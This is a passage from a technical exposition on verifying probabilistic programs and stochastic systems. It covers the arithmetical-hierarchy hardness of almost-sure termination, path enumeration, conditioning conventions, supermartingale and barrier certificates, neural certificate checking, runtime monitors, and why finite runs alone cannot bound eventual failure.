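Kaminski and Katoen worked out exactly how hard it is to decide whether a program halts almost surely. Their results place each question in the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which ranks questions by how many times "there is" and "for every" must alternate to state them. Let $h_k$ be the probability that a program halts within *k* steps. A computer can calculate $h_k$ exactly by following every sequence of random choices for *k* steps. The halting probability *h* is the limit of these values, which never decrease, and for a given number *q*,

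$$h>q\iff\text{there is a }k\text{ with }h_k>q,$$

$$h<q\iff\text{there is a }\delta>0\text{ such that, for every }k,\ h_k<q-\delta.$$

To confirm the first claim, a computer calculates $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$ and so on until one exceeds *q*. This search ends if the claim is true. Questions of this form make up the class $\Sigma^0_1$, which also contains the ordinary halting problem. The second claim belongs to $\Sigma^0_2$. No finite number of calculated values can confirm it, because the next value might be larger.

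The rest of their results concern the *expected outcome* of a program, which is the average final value of one of its variables, counting a run that never halts as 0. The halting probability *h* is a special case, because it equals the expected outcome of a variable that the program sets to 0 at the start and to 1 just before it halts.

| Claim about a program with a given input | Class | The same claim about every input |
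|---|---|---|
| The expected outcome is above *q* | $\Sigma^0_1$ | |
| The expected outcome is below *q* | $\Sigma^0_2$ | |
| The expected outcome is exactly *q* | $\Pi^0_2$ | |
| The program halts almost surely | $\Pi^0_2$ | $\Pi^0_2$ |
| The mean halting time is finite | $\Sigma^0_2$ | $\Pi^0_3$ |

The $\Pi$ classes are like the $\Sigma$ classes except that the statement begins with "for every". Each claim is also *complete* for its class, meaning it is as hard as any other question in the class, so reformulating it could not move it to an easier class.

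The proof for almost-sure halting takes any ordinary program *Q*, with inputs numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and builds a new program from it. The new program uses fair coin tosses to choose input *i* with probability $1/2^{i+1}$, and then runs *Q* on that input. Every input has a positive chance of being chosen, so the new program halts with probability 1 exactly when *Q* halts on all of them. A method that decided almost-sure halting would therefore decide whether an ordinary program halts on every input, which is known to be harder than deciding whether it halts on one. Almost-sure halting is no harder to decide for all inputs than for one, because a single random run can already choose among infinitely many inputs.

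With the same construction, confirming an upper bound below 1 on the halting probability amounts to confirming that *Q* runs forever on some input. Suppose a tester had an imaginary device that could determine whether any ordinary program halts on a given input. The tester could try the inputs one by one until the device showed that *Q* never halts on one of them. The tester could not use the device to confirm that *Q* halts on all inputs, because that would take infinitely many questions.

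Kaminski and Katoen's example for the mean halting time is a program that halts almost surely. It simulates *Q* on input 0 and tosses a coin after each simulated step to decide whether to continue. If *Q* halts on an input, the program waits for $2^x$ steps, where *x* is the number of coin tosses so far, and then moves on to the next input. The program reaches this point with probability $1/2^x$, so each wait adds one step to the mean. If *Q* halts on every input, there are infinitely many waits and the mean is infinite. If *Q* runs forever on some input, there are only finitely many waits and the mean is finite. A tester who simulates this program gets a finite average in either case.

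These results also limit sampling methods. Suppose a randomised test, given a program's source code, reported "below 1" with probability at least 0.95 if the program's halting probability is below 1, and with probability at most 0.05 otherwise. A computer could then follow all the test's possible random choices and add up the probabilities of those that lead to "below 1". The total would eventually exceed one half exactly when the program's halting probability is below 1, so the set of such programs would be in $\Sigma^0_1$, which contradicts the theorem.

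Knowing the smallest transition probability doesn't help either. The programs in these proofs use only fair coins, so $p_{\min}$ is 1/2. With that value, the method of Daca and colleagues could give a sound upper bound for a finite chain, but these programs have infinitely many states.

Kaminski and Katoen later wrote a longer version with Matheja, *On the Hardness of Analyzing Probabilistic Programs*, which RWTH Aachen announced as accepted by the journal *Acta Informatica*. It also covers covariances. Kaminski, Katoen and Matheja (2016) had shown in *Inferring Covariances for Probabilistic Programs* that no algorithm can list all valid lower bounds on a covariance, or all valid upper bounds. Variance, a simple case of covariance, equals the average square minus the square of the average, so a lower bound on it requires an upper bound on the average, and an upper bound on it requires an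 upper bound on the average square. A tester who needs a limit on the variance to justify a confidence interval may therefore face the same difficulty as one who needs an upper bound on the probability.

These theorems imply that no set of proof rules with mechanically checkable proofs can cover every program that halts almost surely, though it may still be possible to prove a bound for a particular program. *Intersection Types and (Positive) Almost-Sure Termination* (2020) contrasts this with ordinary programs, which have complete proof systems because halting is in $\Sigma^0_1$. A record of an ordinary program's finished run is already a proof that it halts. Termination can also still be decidable for restricted classes of randomized programs, such as those in *Deciding Termination of Simple Randomized Loops* (2025).

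### Bounds from finitely many paths

A tester with the source code can analyse whole groups of runs instead of sampling them one at a time. Sankaranarayanan, Chakarov and Gulwani (2013), in *Static Analysis for Probabilistic Programs*, do this to bound the probability that an assertion about a program's variables holds. Their method selects a finite set of *paths*, each a particular sequence of branches through the code. For each path, it uses *symbolic execution*, which leaves the random values as unknowns and collects the conditions under which a run follows that path. For example, if a program draws *x* and *y* uniformly between 0 and 1 and takes a branch when *x* + *y* exceeds 1, the draws that lead to this branch fill half of a square, so its probability is 1/2. With more variables and conditions, the method has to bound the volume of a more complicated region.

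Each chosen path contributes a lower and an upper bound to the answer. The method treats runs that follow none of these paths like the undecided runs of a simulation. If $L$ and $U$ are the total lower and upper bounds for the chosen paths, and $r$ is an upper bound on the probability of the remaining runs, then the true probability lies between $L$ and $U+r$.

For instance, suppose a program throws a die until it shows a six, and we want the probability that the number of throws is even. There is one path for each possible number of throws. The ten shortest paths cover all but $(5/6)^{10}$, or 16.2 per cent, of the probability. Those with an even number of throws have a total probability of 0.381, so the answer lies between 0.381 and 0.543. With thirty paths the range narrows to 0.453–0.457, and the true value is 5/11, or about 0.455. Unlike a confidence interval, this range cannot be wrong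 because of an unlucky sample.

The number of paths can grow much faster than this. The random walks have 6,918 halting paths of up to 19 steps, and in the fair walk these have a total probability of only 82 per cent. *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (2020) describes related methods that sample the paths, analyse each sampled path symbolically, and infer bounds from them.

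If a program has a positive probability of never halting, adding more paths cannot close the gap between the lower and upper bounds on its halting probability. In the walk that moves up with probability 2/3, the same 6,918 paths have a total probability of 0.492, so the halting probability lies between 0.492 and 1. Adding every longer halting path would raise the lower bound to 0.5 and leave the upper bound at 1.

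Zaiser and colleagues start from the same idea in a method they call *residual mass semantics*. They unroll each loop a limited number of times and use the probability of the runs still inside the loop to get an upper bound. The method gives a bound for every program in their language, but the bounds are guaranteed to converge to the exact answer only if the program halts almost surely. The method also can't bound the average of a quantity that has no upper limit, such as the number of throws, because the few runs still going might end with enormous values.

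Their other method addresses this by looking for a geometric bound on the whole distribution, so that large values become exponentially less likely. A solver searches for a *contraction invariant*, a bound that shrinks by at least a fixed factor with each loop iteration. If one exists, it also gives upper bounds on averages. Such bounds exist for most of the examples that Zaiser and colleagues found in the literature, but the search does not scale to very large programs.

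When a program draws continuous random values, each run usually has probability zero, so adding up the probabilities of individual halting runs gives only the trivial lower bound of 0. A paper presented at the programming languages conference SPLASH (2021) instead groups runs whose random values lie in given intervals. These intervals have positive probabilities, and enumerating them gives lower bounds as close to the true value as desired.

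### Proving a lower bound

Unrolling a loop for any number of rounds gives a lower bound on the exact value, and *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (2026) uses the fact that these bounds converge to that value. For the walk with probability 2/3, the chances of halting within one, three and five steps are 0.333, 0.407 and 0.440, and the exact value is 0.5. No finite number of rounds reaches the exact value, so researchers have looked for proofs that cover all rounds at once.

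The obvious rule for proving a lower bound on the halting probability is wrong. Under this rule, if $I(0)=1$ and one step of the program never lowers $I$ on average, then $I(n)$ is at most the halting probability from each counter value *n*. But a constant bound of 1 always meets these conditions. In the walk with probability 2/3, the average after one step is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 = 1, so the rule would imply that the walk halts almost surely, although half of its runs never halt. This is the same mistake as choosing the wrong solution of the equation for *h*.

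*Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) discusses this failure and gives rules that fix it by adding assumptions about halting. Such a rule is useful when the tester already knows that the program halts and wants to bound something else, such as its average result. The paper also gives a rule that needs no such assumptions and replaces the single bound with an increasing sequence of bounds. SPLASH (2023) included another rule for programs that may run forever. One of its examples is a random walk on a three-dimensional grid, which returns to its starting point with probability only about 0.34.

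*Supermartingales for Unique Fixed Points* (2025) also concerns proofs of lower bounds. *Disproving (Positive) Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Term Rewriting via Random Walks* (2026) is about showing that a program halts with probability less than 1. This can be proved by finding a function of the program's state that gives an upper bound below 1 on that probability.

### Programs that condition on observations

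Many probabilistic programs describe what someone should believe after seeing evidence. An *observe* instruction rejects every run that disagrees with the evidence, and the answer is a probability among the remaining runs. If some runs never halt, the answer depends on whether they count as remaining.

In a small example from *Conditioning in Probabilistic Programming* (Jansen, Kaminski and colleagues, 2015), a program first tosses a fair coin to decide whether to enter an endless loop. If it doesn't, it tosses two more fair coins and observes that at least one of them is heads. The question is how likely the last coin is to be heads. In 1,000 typical runs, 500 never halt, 125 halt with two tails and are rejected, and 375 pass the observation. The last coin is heads in 250 of the runs that pass.

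If the tester drops the runs that never halt, the answer is 250/375, or 2/3, which is the probability of heads given that the program halts and passes the observation. If the tester keeps them, because no observation has rejected them, the answer is 250/875, or 2/7, which is the probability of halting with heads given that no observation fails. Both answers are correct, but Jansen and colleagues prefer to keep the non-halting runs. They point out that dropping them, as the language R2 does, makes a failed observation equivalent to an endless loop.

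Dropping non-halting runs can hide a fault in a program. Suppose one program only loops forever. If the tester keeps non-halting runs, the probability of any result is 0. Now suppose a second program tosses a coin repeatedly, continues after heads, and contains an observation that rejects tails. The only run that passes every observation is an endless series of heads, which has probability zero, so the answer is 0/0, which is undefined. If the tester drops non-halting runs, both programs give 0/0, and the tester can no longer distinguish an endless loop from evidence that rules out every run.

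Both conventions remain in use. *Formally Verified Samplers From Probabilistic Programs With Loops and Conditioning* (2022) keeps non-halting runs in the denominator, following the 2018 version of Olmedo and colleagues' work. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* instead divides by the probability of halting and passing. Two tools could therefore report 2/7 and 2/3 for the same program even if neither has a bug.

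When a simulation has a cut-off, the tester may not know that the 500 unfinished runs are in an endless loop. If they all halted later with the last coin showing heads, the answer would be 750/875, or 6/7. If they all failed the observation, it would be 2/3. If they never halted and the tester kept them, it would be 2/7. Without knowing more about the program, and leaving sampling error aside, the tester can conclude from the 1,000 runs only that the answer is between 2/7 and 6/7.

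## Bounding all future time through a condition on a single step

Someone who has the program, or another model of the system, doesn't always need to find out what the unfinished runs will do. A *certificate* is a function of the state whose average change in a single step limits what can happen at any later time. To bound the probability of eventual failure, the function *V* must meet three conditions:

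$$V(x)\ge 0\ \text{ for every state } x,\qquad V(x)\ge 1\ \text{ for every failure state } x,$$

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,V(\text{next state})\mid x\,]\le V(x)\ \text{ for every other state } x.$$

The probability that a run from *x* ever fails is then at most *V*(*x*).

To see why, suppose each run freezes when it fails. The average of *V* over all runs starts at *V*(*x*) and never rises, so after *k* steps it is at most *V*(*x*). *V* is at least 1 for runs that have failed by then and at least 0 for the others, so the average is at least the probability of failure by step *k*. That probability is therefore at most *V*(*x*). Since this bound is the same for every *k*, it also holds for the probability of eventual failure.

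A *supermartingale* is a random sequence that never rises on average, whatever has happened so far. The argument above proves a case of *Ville's inequality* for such sequences. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) use a scaled form of the inequality, in which a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 ever reaches *b* with probability at most 1/*b*.

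### The upward-drifting walk

Take the walk that goes up with probability 2/3 and down with probability 1/3, and treat 0 as the failure state. Let $V(x)=2^{-x}$, which is 1 at 0 and positive everywhere else. From any *x* above 0, the average after one step is

$$\tfrac23\cdot 2^{-(x+1)}+\tfrac13\cdot 2^{-(x-1)}=\left(\tfrac13+\tfrac23\right)2^{-x}=2^{-x}.$$

The function doesn't rise on average, so the probability that the walk ever reaches 0 is at most $2^{-x}$, which is also the true value. Simulation alone gave an upper bound of 1.

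The tester can use any function that meets the conditions, even if another would give a tighter bound. The function $0.7^x$ meets them because its average after one step is 0.943 times the old value, but its bound starting from 20 is looser, at 0.0008 instead of about one in a million. The average of $0.4^x$ rises by 10 per cent per step, so that function gives no bound. For the fair walk, the only function of this form that meets the conditions is the constant 1, and its bound of 1 is correct.

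Slow runs cause no difficulty here. In the slow chain, where each step leads to failure with probability 0.00001 and to the dead state with probability 0.00005, let *V* be 1 at failure, 0 at the dead state and *v* at the start. The one-step condition is 0.00001 + 0.99994*v* ≤ *v*, which holds when *v* is at least 1/6, the true probability of failure. In the corridor chain, *V* can be 1 throughout the corridor, and its average after the first step is 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.5, which is again the true probability.

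### Barrier certificates

Control engineers call such functions *barrier certificates*. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, applied them to systems, such as vehicles, that move continuously under random disturbances. These systems don't move in steps, so the condition is that the average rate of change of *V* is never positive. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas published the method in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007).

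Their main contribution was a way for a computer to find *V*. If polynomials describe the system, the program writes *V* as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and turns each condition into a requirement that some polynomial is never negative. Proving this directly is hard, but a polynomial that is a sum of squares can't be negative, and a solver can search for such sums efficiently. The solver also minimises the highest value of *V* among the starting states, which is the failure bound. Polynomials of higher degree can give a tighter bound but take more computation.

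Prajna's bound covers all time, but only for a process that stops when it leaves a chosen bounded region, so it excludes failures that happen after a run leaves the region. To cover those failures, an engineer can treat leaving the region as a failure, which requires *V* to be at least 1 on the boundary.

### Bounds that leak

Steinhardt and Tedrake noted in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* that many machines have no such certificate. If the random disturbance doesn't vanish near the machine's intended resting point, *V* cannot keep falling there. With Gaussian disturbances, which can be arbitrarily large, such a machine eventually leaves any bounded region with probability 1, so no bound below 1 on the probability of leaving can hold for all time.

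They therefore let *V* rise on average by up to *c* per step, a relaxation that they credit to earlier work by Kushner. After *T* steps the average of *V* over the frozen runs is at most *V*(*x*) + *cT*, so

$$\Pr(\text{failure within } T\text{ steps})\le V(x)+cT.$$

With a starting value of 0.001 and a *c* of one in a million, the bound is 0.002 after 1,000 steps. It reaches 1 after 999,000 steps and is uninformative from then on.

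In one of their examples, a controller balances a pendulum upright, and failure means leaning more than 30 degrees within an hour, or 360,000 steps. They bounded the probability of failure below 1 in 1,000 for a fairly large set of starting positions. Their parameters imply that *V* can rise by about 8.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per step, which adds 0.0003 to the bound every hour. At this rate, the bound would reach 1 after about four and a half months. A simplified linear model gives an estimated hourly risk of about one in ten billion, so most of the bound's growth comes from the method rather than the pendulum.

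The bound was also loose for a *rimless wheel*, a set of spokes that rolls down an uneven slope and serves as a simple model of walking. By approximating the disturbance as Gaussian, Steinhardt and Tedrake could guarantee a failure probability of at most 50 per cent over 12,647 impacts. A calculation on a grid of states had put the mean time to failure at 643,600 impacts. If failures occur at a constant rate, half of all runs would last more than about 446,000 impacts, 35 times as long as the guarantee. Without the Gaussian approximation, the guarantee covered only 50 impacts.

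Later work still used the relaxed condition for properties with a time limit. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) uses it to bound the probability of reaching a set of states within a finite horizon. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) points out that an earlier bound of this kind assumed that a run never leaves the set of states under study, and calls this assumption strong.

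If *V* instead shrinks on average by a fixed factor per step, the tester can also bound the probability of a late failure. In the upward-drifting walk, $0.7^x$ shrinks on average to 0.943 of its value at each step. The probability that a walk from 1 reaches 0 only after step *n* is therefore at most $0.7\times 0.943^n$, which is below one in a million for *n* = 230. The tester can then stop each run after 230 steps and add one millionth to the upper end of the interval. *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (2020) applies the same idea to continuous-time systems. For any chosen level, it finds a time after which the probability of failure is below that level, so the tester only has to check the period up to that time.

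### From certain halting to halting with a given probability

Researchers in program analysis used similar functions to prove that programs halt. According to McIver and colleagues, Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan showed in 2013 that a program halts with probability 1 if it has a *ranking supermartingale*, a non-negative function that falls on average by at least a fixed amount $\eta$ at every step until the program halts. The function can't fall below 0, so the mean halting time is at most its starting value divided by $\eta$. For example, suppose a program halts when a counter reaches 0, and each step lowers the counter by 1 with probability 2/3 or raises it by 1 with probability 1/3. The counter falls by 1/3 per step on average, so if it starts at 1, the mean halting time is at most three steps.

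The fair walk halts with probability 1, but its mean halting time is infinite, so it has no ranking supermartingale. McIver and colleagues cover more such programs with a rule that doesn't require a fixed average decrease.

A program that halts with probability 0.999 needs a different argument. *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (2016) introduced the *stochastic invariant*, a set of states that a run leaves with probability at most *p*. If the program has a ranking supermartingale on this set, a run either halts or leaves the set, so the program halts with probability at least 1 − *p*.

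For example, suppose the downward-drifting counter starts at 10 and enters an endless loop if it ever reaches 20. The function $2^{x-20}$ is 1 at 20 and doesn't rise on average, because 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1. The counter therefore reaches 20 with probability at most $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. Below 20, the counter's value is a ranking supermartingale. Together, the two functions prove that the program halts with probability at least 0.999.

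In 2022, Chatterjee and colleagues described the stochastic invariant by such a function, the *stochastic invariant indicator*. *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (2024) explains that every stochastic invariant has an indicator, which can map each state to the probability that a run from that state leaves the set. A suitable function therefore always exists, but finding it and proving its conditions can be impossible for some programs, because upper bounds on halting are hard to establish in general.

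### Proving a certificate that simulation proposed

Simulation can help find a certificate whose guarantee does not depend on the simulation. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) trains two neural networks together, one to control the system and one to serve as *V*. The goal is a *reach-avoid* property, which requires the system to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. *V* must be small at the start and large in unsafe states, and must fall by a fixed amount on average until the run reaches the target.

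*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) improved the checking step. A *learner* trains *V* on randomly chosen states and estimates each one-step average from a limited number of random disturbances. A *verifier* divides the whole state space into small cells. For each cell, it calculates an upper limit on the average of *V* after one step from the centre and checks that this limit is below the lowest value of *V* in the cell by a safety margin.

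The margin covers the states that the verifier doesn't check individually. It is the size of the cell multiplied by a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how much a function can change per unit of distance. If a cell fails the check, the verifier divides it further or returns it to the learner as a counterexample.

High probabilities make this difficult. To prove success with probability 99.9999 per cent, *V* must rise from at most 1 at the start to at least a million in unsafe states. Such a steep function has a large Lipschitz constant, so it needs tiny cells. Badings and colleagues trained the network to represent the logarithm of *V*, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. In one of their examples, this allowed cells more than 60 times as wide in each dimension. They verified properties with probabilities as high as 99.9999 per cent.

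The result is a proof about the model and has no confidence level, because the verifier checks every state and every possible disturbance. A poor sample can slow the learner but can't make the verifier accept a false certificate. A tester relying on sampling would need about 3 million runs, all reaching the target safely, to support the same one-in-a-million limit at 95 per cent confidence. Neither method bounds the chance of failure after the system reaches the target, unless the system stops there.

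The number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) builds bounds on *V* over whole regions into the training. It reports that this approach scales much better than existing methods but reaches its practical limit at around five dimensions.

### Testing the one-step condition at sampled states

Without a model, nobody can prove the one-step condition, but a tester who can start the system in any chosen state can check it by sampling. The tester runs the system for one step from the same state many times and averages *V* over the resulting states. The *excess* is this average minus the value of *V* at the starting state. *V* is a certificate only if the excess is at most 0 in every state.

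The tester can measure only finitely many states, and *V* could rise sharply at an untested one, so the tester also needs a Lipschitz constant for the excess. Suppose the states fill a cube with sides of length 1, and the excess changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, measured along the coordinate that differs most. The tester measures the excess to within 0.01 on a grid where every state is within 0.01 of a tested one. If every measured excess is at most −0.03, the true excess is everywhere at most −0.03 + 0.01 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.

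This grid has 50 points in one dimension, 2,500 in two, about 312 million in five and about 10¹⁷ in ten. Measuring the average at each point also requires many next states.

Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, use random states instead of a grid and fit a polynomial *V* to the data. Their error calculation has two main parts:

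- **Untested states.** With high confidence, the fitted function violates its conditions only on states with a small total probability *q* under the sampling distribution. The value of *q* falls as the number of tested states rises. The tester must know a radius *r* such that the states within *r* of any given state have a probability of at least *q*. A violation can then exceed the worst tested value by at most the Lipschitz constant times *r*.
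- **Measured averages.** If the variance of *V* after one step is at most *M*, Chebyshev's inequality says that $M/(d^2\alpha)$ next states are enough to measure one average to within *d*, with a chance of error of at most $\alpha$. With *M*, *d* and $\alpha$ all at 0.01, this is 10,000 next states.

For uniform sampling, the required number of states again grows exponentially with the dimension.

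The second part of their proof has a gap. Chebyshev's inequality covers one state and a function chosen in advance, but the proof applies it to all tested states at once and to a function fitted to the same data. A tester can repair this by choosing *V* before drawing fresh data and dividing $\alpha$ by the number of tested states. With 1,000 states, Chebyshev's inequality then requires 10 million sampled next states per tested state. Capping *V* at 1 allows the tester to use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which requires only about 58,000, and the capped function still meets all three conditions.

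The Lipschitz constant is harder to obtain. Salamati and colleagues derive it from known limits on the system, but also suggest estimating it from pairs of sampled states. Such an estimate can miss a small region where the function is very steep, just as simulations can miss a rare transition. If it does, the stated confidence is no longer justified.

Even with a correct constant, their guarantee is statistical, and it covers only a finite horizon because it allows *V* to rise by *c* per step. Measurement error makes this allowance hard to avoid. In the upward-drifting walk, the average of $2^{-x}$ stays exactly constant, so no measurement with a positive margin of error can confirm that it doesn't rise. A function that fell by a fixed amount on average at each step would leave room for the error, but a non-negative function can't keep falling that way forever. A test with a fixed margin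 can therefore support a bound for all time only if the runs end, for example at a target or in a state already known to be safe.

A tester can also ignore the one-step condition and simulate whole runs from the states that a learned certificate marks as safe. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes such checks, which don't require the certificate to be correct. They bound the share of runs that become unsafe within a fixed time, with a separate allowance for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

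### Checking a certificate after deployment

A proved certificate can still fail in the real system if the model is wrong. Suppose the walk goes up with probability 0.6 instead of 2/3. The average of $2^{-x}$ then rises by 10 per cent per step, and the true probability of reaching 0 from 20 is about 0.0003, more than 300 times the certified bound.

Giacobbe and colleagues built a monitor that checks for such errors during a single run of the deployed system. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets that *V* will rise by more than the certificate allows. The bets are set so that its wealth can't grow on average while the one-step condition holds. By Ville's inequality, the probability that its wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5 per cent, so an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5 per cent chance of being false, however long the monitor runs.

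In one example, a robot climbs a hill in small steps, and the certificate holds if the robot slips back with probability at most 1/4 on each step. If the monitor stakes half its wealth on each step, a slip multiplies its wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. At a slip probability of 1/4, the average factor is exactly 1. If the slip probability is 1/2, wealth grows and typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

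In one set of experiments, Giacobbe and colleagues took 16 pairs of learned controllers and certificates from Badings and colleagues and changed how the systems behaved, creating 48 settings with 50 runs each. They then compared ways of choosing the stake. A monitor that gave all past observations equal weight raised an alarm in 10.7 per cent of runs, and one that favoured recent observations did so in 10.8 per cent. A monitor that favoured observations from nearby states raised an alarm in 43.1 per cent, probably because many violations affected only part of the state space. These alarm rates would equal detection rates only if every changed system violated its certificate.

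In a separate set of control problems, the true one-step averages were known. When a controller lost 5 per cent of its strength, the certificate's condition failed at every step, yet each monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half of the 50 runs. With a 20 per cent loss, the violation was about four times as large, and every monitor raised an alarm in every run. The number of observations that guarantees detection falls with the square of the violation's size. In a model of water tanks, about 5.5 per cent of observations violated the condition, but no monitor raised an alarm in any of the 50 runs. The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't confirm the certified bound on failure.

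## 2021–2024: why finite runs alone cannot bound an eventual failure

Every valid upper bound so far on the probability of eventual failure has relied on a fact that did not come from the runs, such as the graph of the chain, its smallest transition probability $p_{\min}$ or a certificate. A short proof shows that no analysis of the runs alone could have replaced these facts. In 2021, two groups studying agents that learn by trial and error published closely related theorems, and other work has identified further facts that can make such a bound possible.

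### Two systems that look alike

Two systems each have a working state and a failure state. The *safe system* stays in the working state for ever. The *leaky system* moves from the working state to the failure state with probability *q* > 0 at each step. It survives *n* steps with probability $(1-q)^n$, which goes to zero as *n* grows, so it eventually fails with probability 1, however small *q* is.

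A tester examines one of these systems and reports an upper bound *U* on its eventual-failure probability. The tester may restart the system, decide after each step whether to continue, and make random choices, as long as the test ends with probability 1 on the safe system. The method is valid if, on every system, *U* is at least the true value with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The true value for the leaky system is 1, so a valid method must report *U* = 1 on that system with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

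The test may have no fixed length. But because it ends with probability 1 on the safe system, for any small number $\eta$ there is some *n* such that it ends within *n* steps with probability at least $1-\eta$. Let *r* be the probability that the tester of the safe system finishes within *n* steps and reports a bound below 1. On the leaky system, *n* steps pass without a failure with probability $(1-q)^n$, and the tester then sees and does exactly the same things. The tester of the leaky system therefore reports a bound below 1 with probability at least $r(1-q)^n$. A valid method allows this with probability at most $\alpha$, so

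$$r\,(1-q)^n\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } q>0.$$

The number *n* came from the safe system and does not depend on *q*. As *q* shrinks towards zero, $(1-q)^n$ approaches 1, so *r* is at most $\alpha$. Tests that take longer than *n* steps add at most $\eta$, which can be as small as we like. Hence

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{safe}}(U=1)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.05, a tester of a perfectly safe system must report the useless bound of 1 at least 95 per cent of the time, however much computing power the tester has. A tester could do equally well without running the system, by reporting 0 with probability 5 per cent and 1 otherwise.

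The same argument applies to systems that sometimes fail. If we treat the goal in the three-way chain as the failure state, the probability of eventual failure is 1/6. If every other state, including the dead one, is given an extra chance *q* of moving to failure at each step, that probability becomes 1, but for small enough *q* the tester will almost certainly see no difference. A valid upper bound for the original chain must therefore also equal 1 at least 95 per cent of the time. Lower bounds don't have this problem, and the runs can still give a useful upper bound on the risk over a deployment of known length.

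Both systems have two states, so knowing the number of states doesn't help, but knowing $p_{\min}$ does if the tester can see which state the system is in. If the tester knows that no transition has a probability below one in a million, the inequality has to hold only for *q* of at least one in a million, and a large enough *n* satisfies it. The inequality also gives a minimum length for the test. To report a bound below 1 for the safe system at least 90 per cent of the time, with $\alpha$ = 0.05, the tester needs $(1-p_{\min})^n\le 0.05/0.9$, which takes about $2.9/p_{\min}$ steps. The method of Daca and colleagues also needs a number of visits proportional to $1/p_{\min}$, so this part of its computing time is unavoidable.

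### A hidden countdown

Suppose a device contains a counter that starts at *K* and falls by one at each step, and the device fails when the counter reaches 0. The tester can see only whether the device is working. A counter in a controller's software that overflows after months of continuous use would behave like this.

Every transition in this system has probability 1, so $p_{\min}$ has its highest possible value, yet the device is certain to fail. A test of fewer than *K* steps cannot distinguish this system from the safe one. The earlier proof therefore works with a large *K* in place of a small *q*, and again the tester must report a bound of 1 at least 95 per cent of the time.

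Candidate detection, which stops a run once it has revisited a set of states often enough, fails badly here if the tester treats "working" as a single state. With a lower bound of 0.5 on $p_{\min}$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the tester would declare this state closed after about 11 visits. If the tester could see the counter, the run would continue until it failed, as in the corridor chain.

Restarts also matter here, whereas in the leaky system only the total number of steps matters. If each restart resets the counter, 18,445 runs of 1,000 steps will never reveal a countdown of 1,001, but a single run of 1,001 steps would.

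A countdown from *K* needs *K* + 1 states, so a tester who knows both the number of states and $p_{\min}$ can rule out long countdowns. From these two numbers, the tester can calculate the required run length in advance. It is very long, but it remains valid when the states are hidden, because the tester only has to see failures. Neither number alone is enough when the states are hidden, because the leaky system has only two states and the countdown has a $p_{\min}$ of 1.

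### Which goals an agent can learn

The published theorems concern *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns to act by trying actions and observing the results. The usual model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a Markov chain in which the probabilities of the next state also depend on an action the agent chooses. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The agent doesn't know the probabilities and looks for a policy that is likely to satisfy a goal written in linear temporal logic (LTL), such as "never fail". A policy is *$\varepsilon$-optimal* if its probability of satisfying the goal is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

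In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked which LTL formulas an agent can learn with a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. They call a formula learnable if a single algorithm produces an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy with probability at least $1-\alpha$ in every environment, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$. The number of transitions the algorithm samples may grow at most polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\alpha$, the number of states and the number of actions.

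They proved that an LTL formula is learnable if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that for some horizon *H*, the first *H* steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula. "No failure in the first 1,000 steps" is finitary, but "never fail" and "eventually reach the goal" are not, because for any *H*, the first *H* steps of some runs leave the outcome undecided.

The proof of the negative half uses two environments in which the agent starts in a waiting state and has two actions. One action leads to the goal with probability *q*, the other leads to a trap with probability *q*, and otherwise the agent keeps waiting. The environments differ only in which action leads to the goal. In each, the best policy reaches the goal with probability 1. For any policy, the probabilities of success in the two environments add up to 1, so every policy is at least 1/2 below the best probability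 in at least one of them.

Until the agent has left the waiting state at least once, it has no evidence about which environment it is in. In that case, the chance of producing a good policy is at most 1/2 in at least one of the environments. After *N* samples, the agent has seen no exit with probability at least $(1-q)^N$. The guarantee therefore requires $\tfrac12(1-q)^N\le\alpha$, or

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2\alpha)}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

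For $\alpha$ = 0.05, this is 230 samples when *q* is 0.01, and about 23 billion when *q* is one in ten billion. No sample size computed only from $\varepsilon$, $\alpha$ and the numbers of states and actions, polynomial or not, is large enough for every *q*. The result holds even if the agent can sample the next state from any state and action without having to reach that state first.

To extend the proof to all other non-finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues look for one of two kinds of repeating pattern. The first kind satisfies the formula if it repeats for ever, but the same continuation can cause a violation after any number of repetitions. For "never fail", this pattern is an endless series of working states. The second kind violates the formula if it repeats for ever, but can still be continued in a way that satisfies it at any time, as with "eventually reach the goal". They prove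 that every non-finitary formula has a pattern of at least one of these kinds, and build a pair of environments around it.

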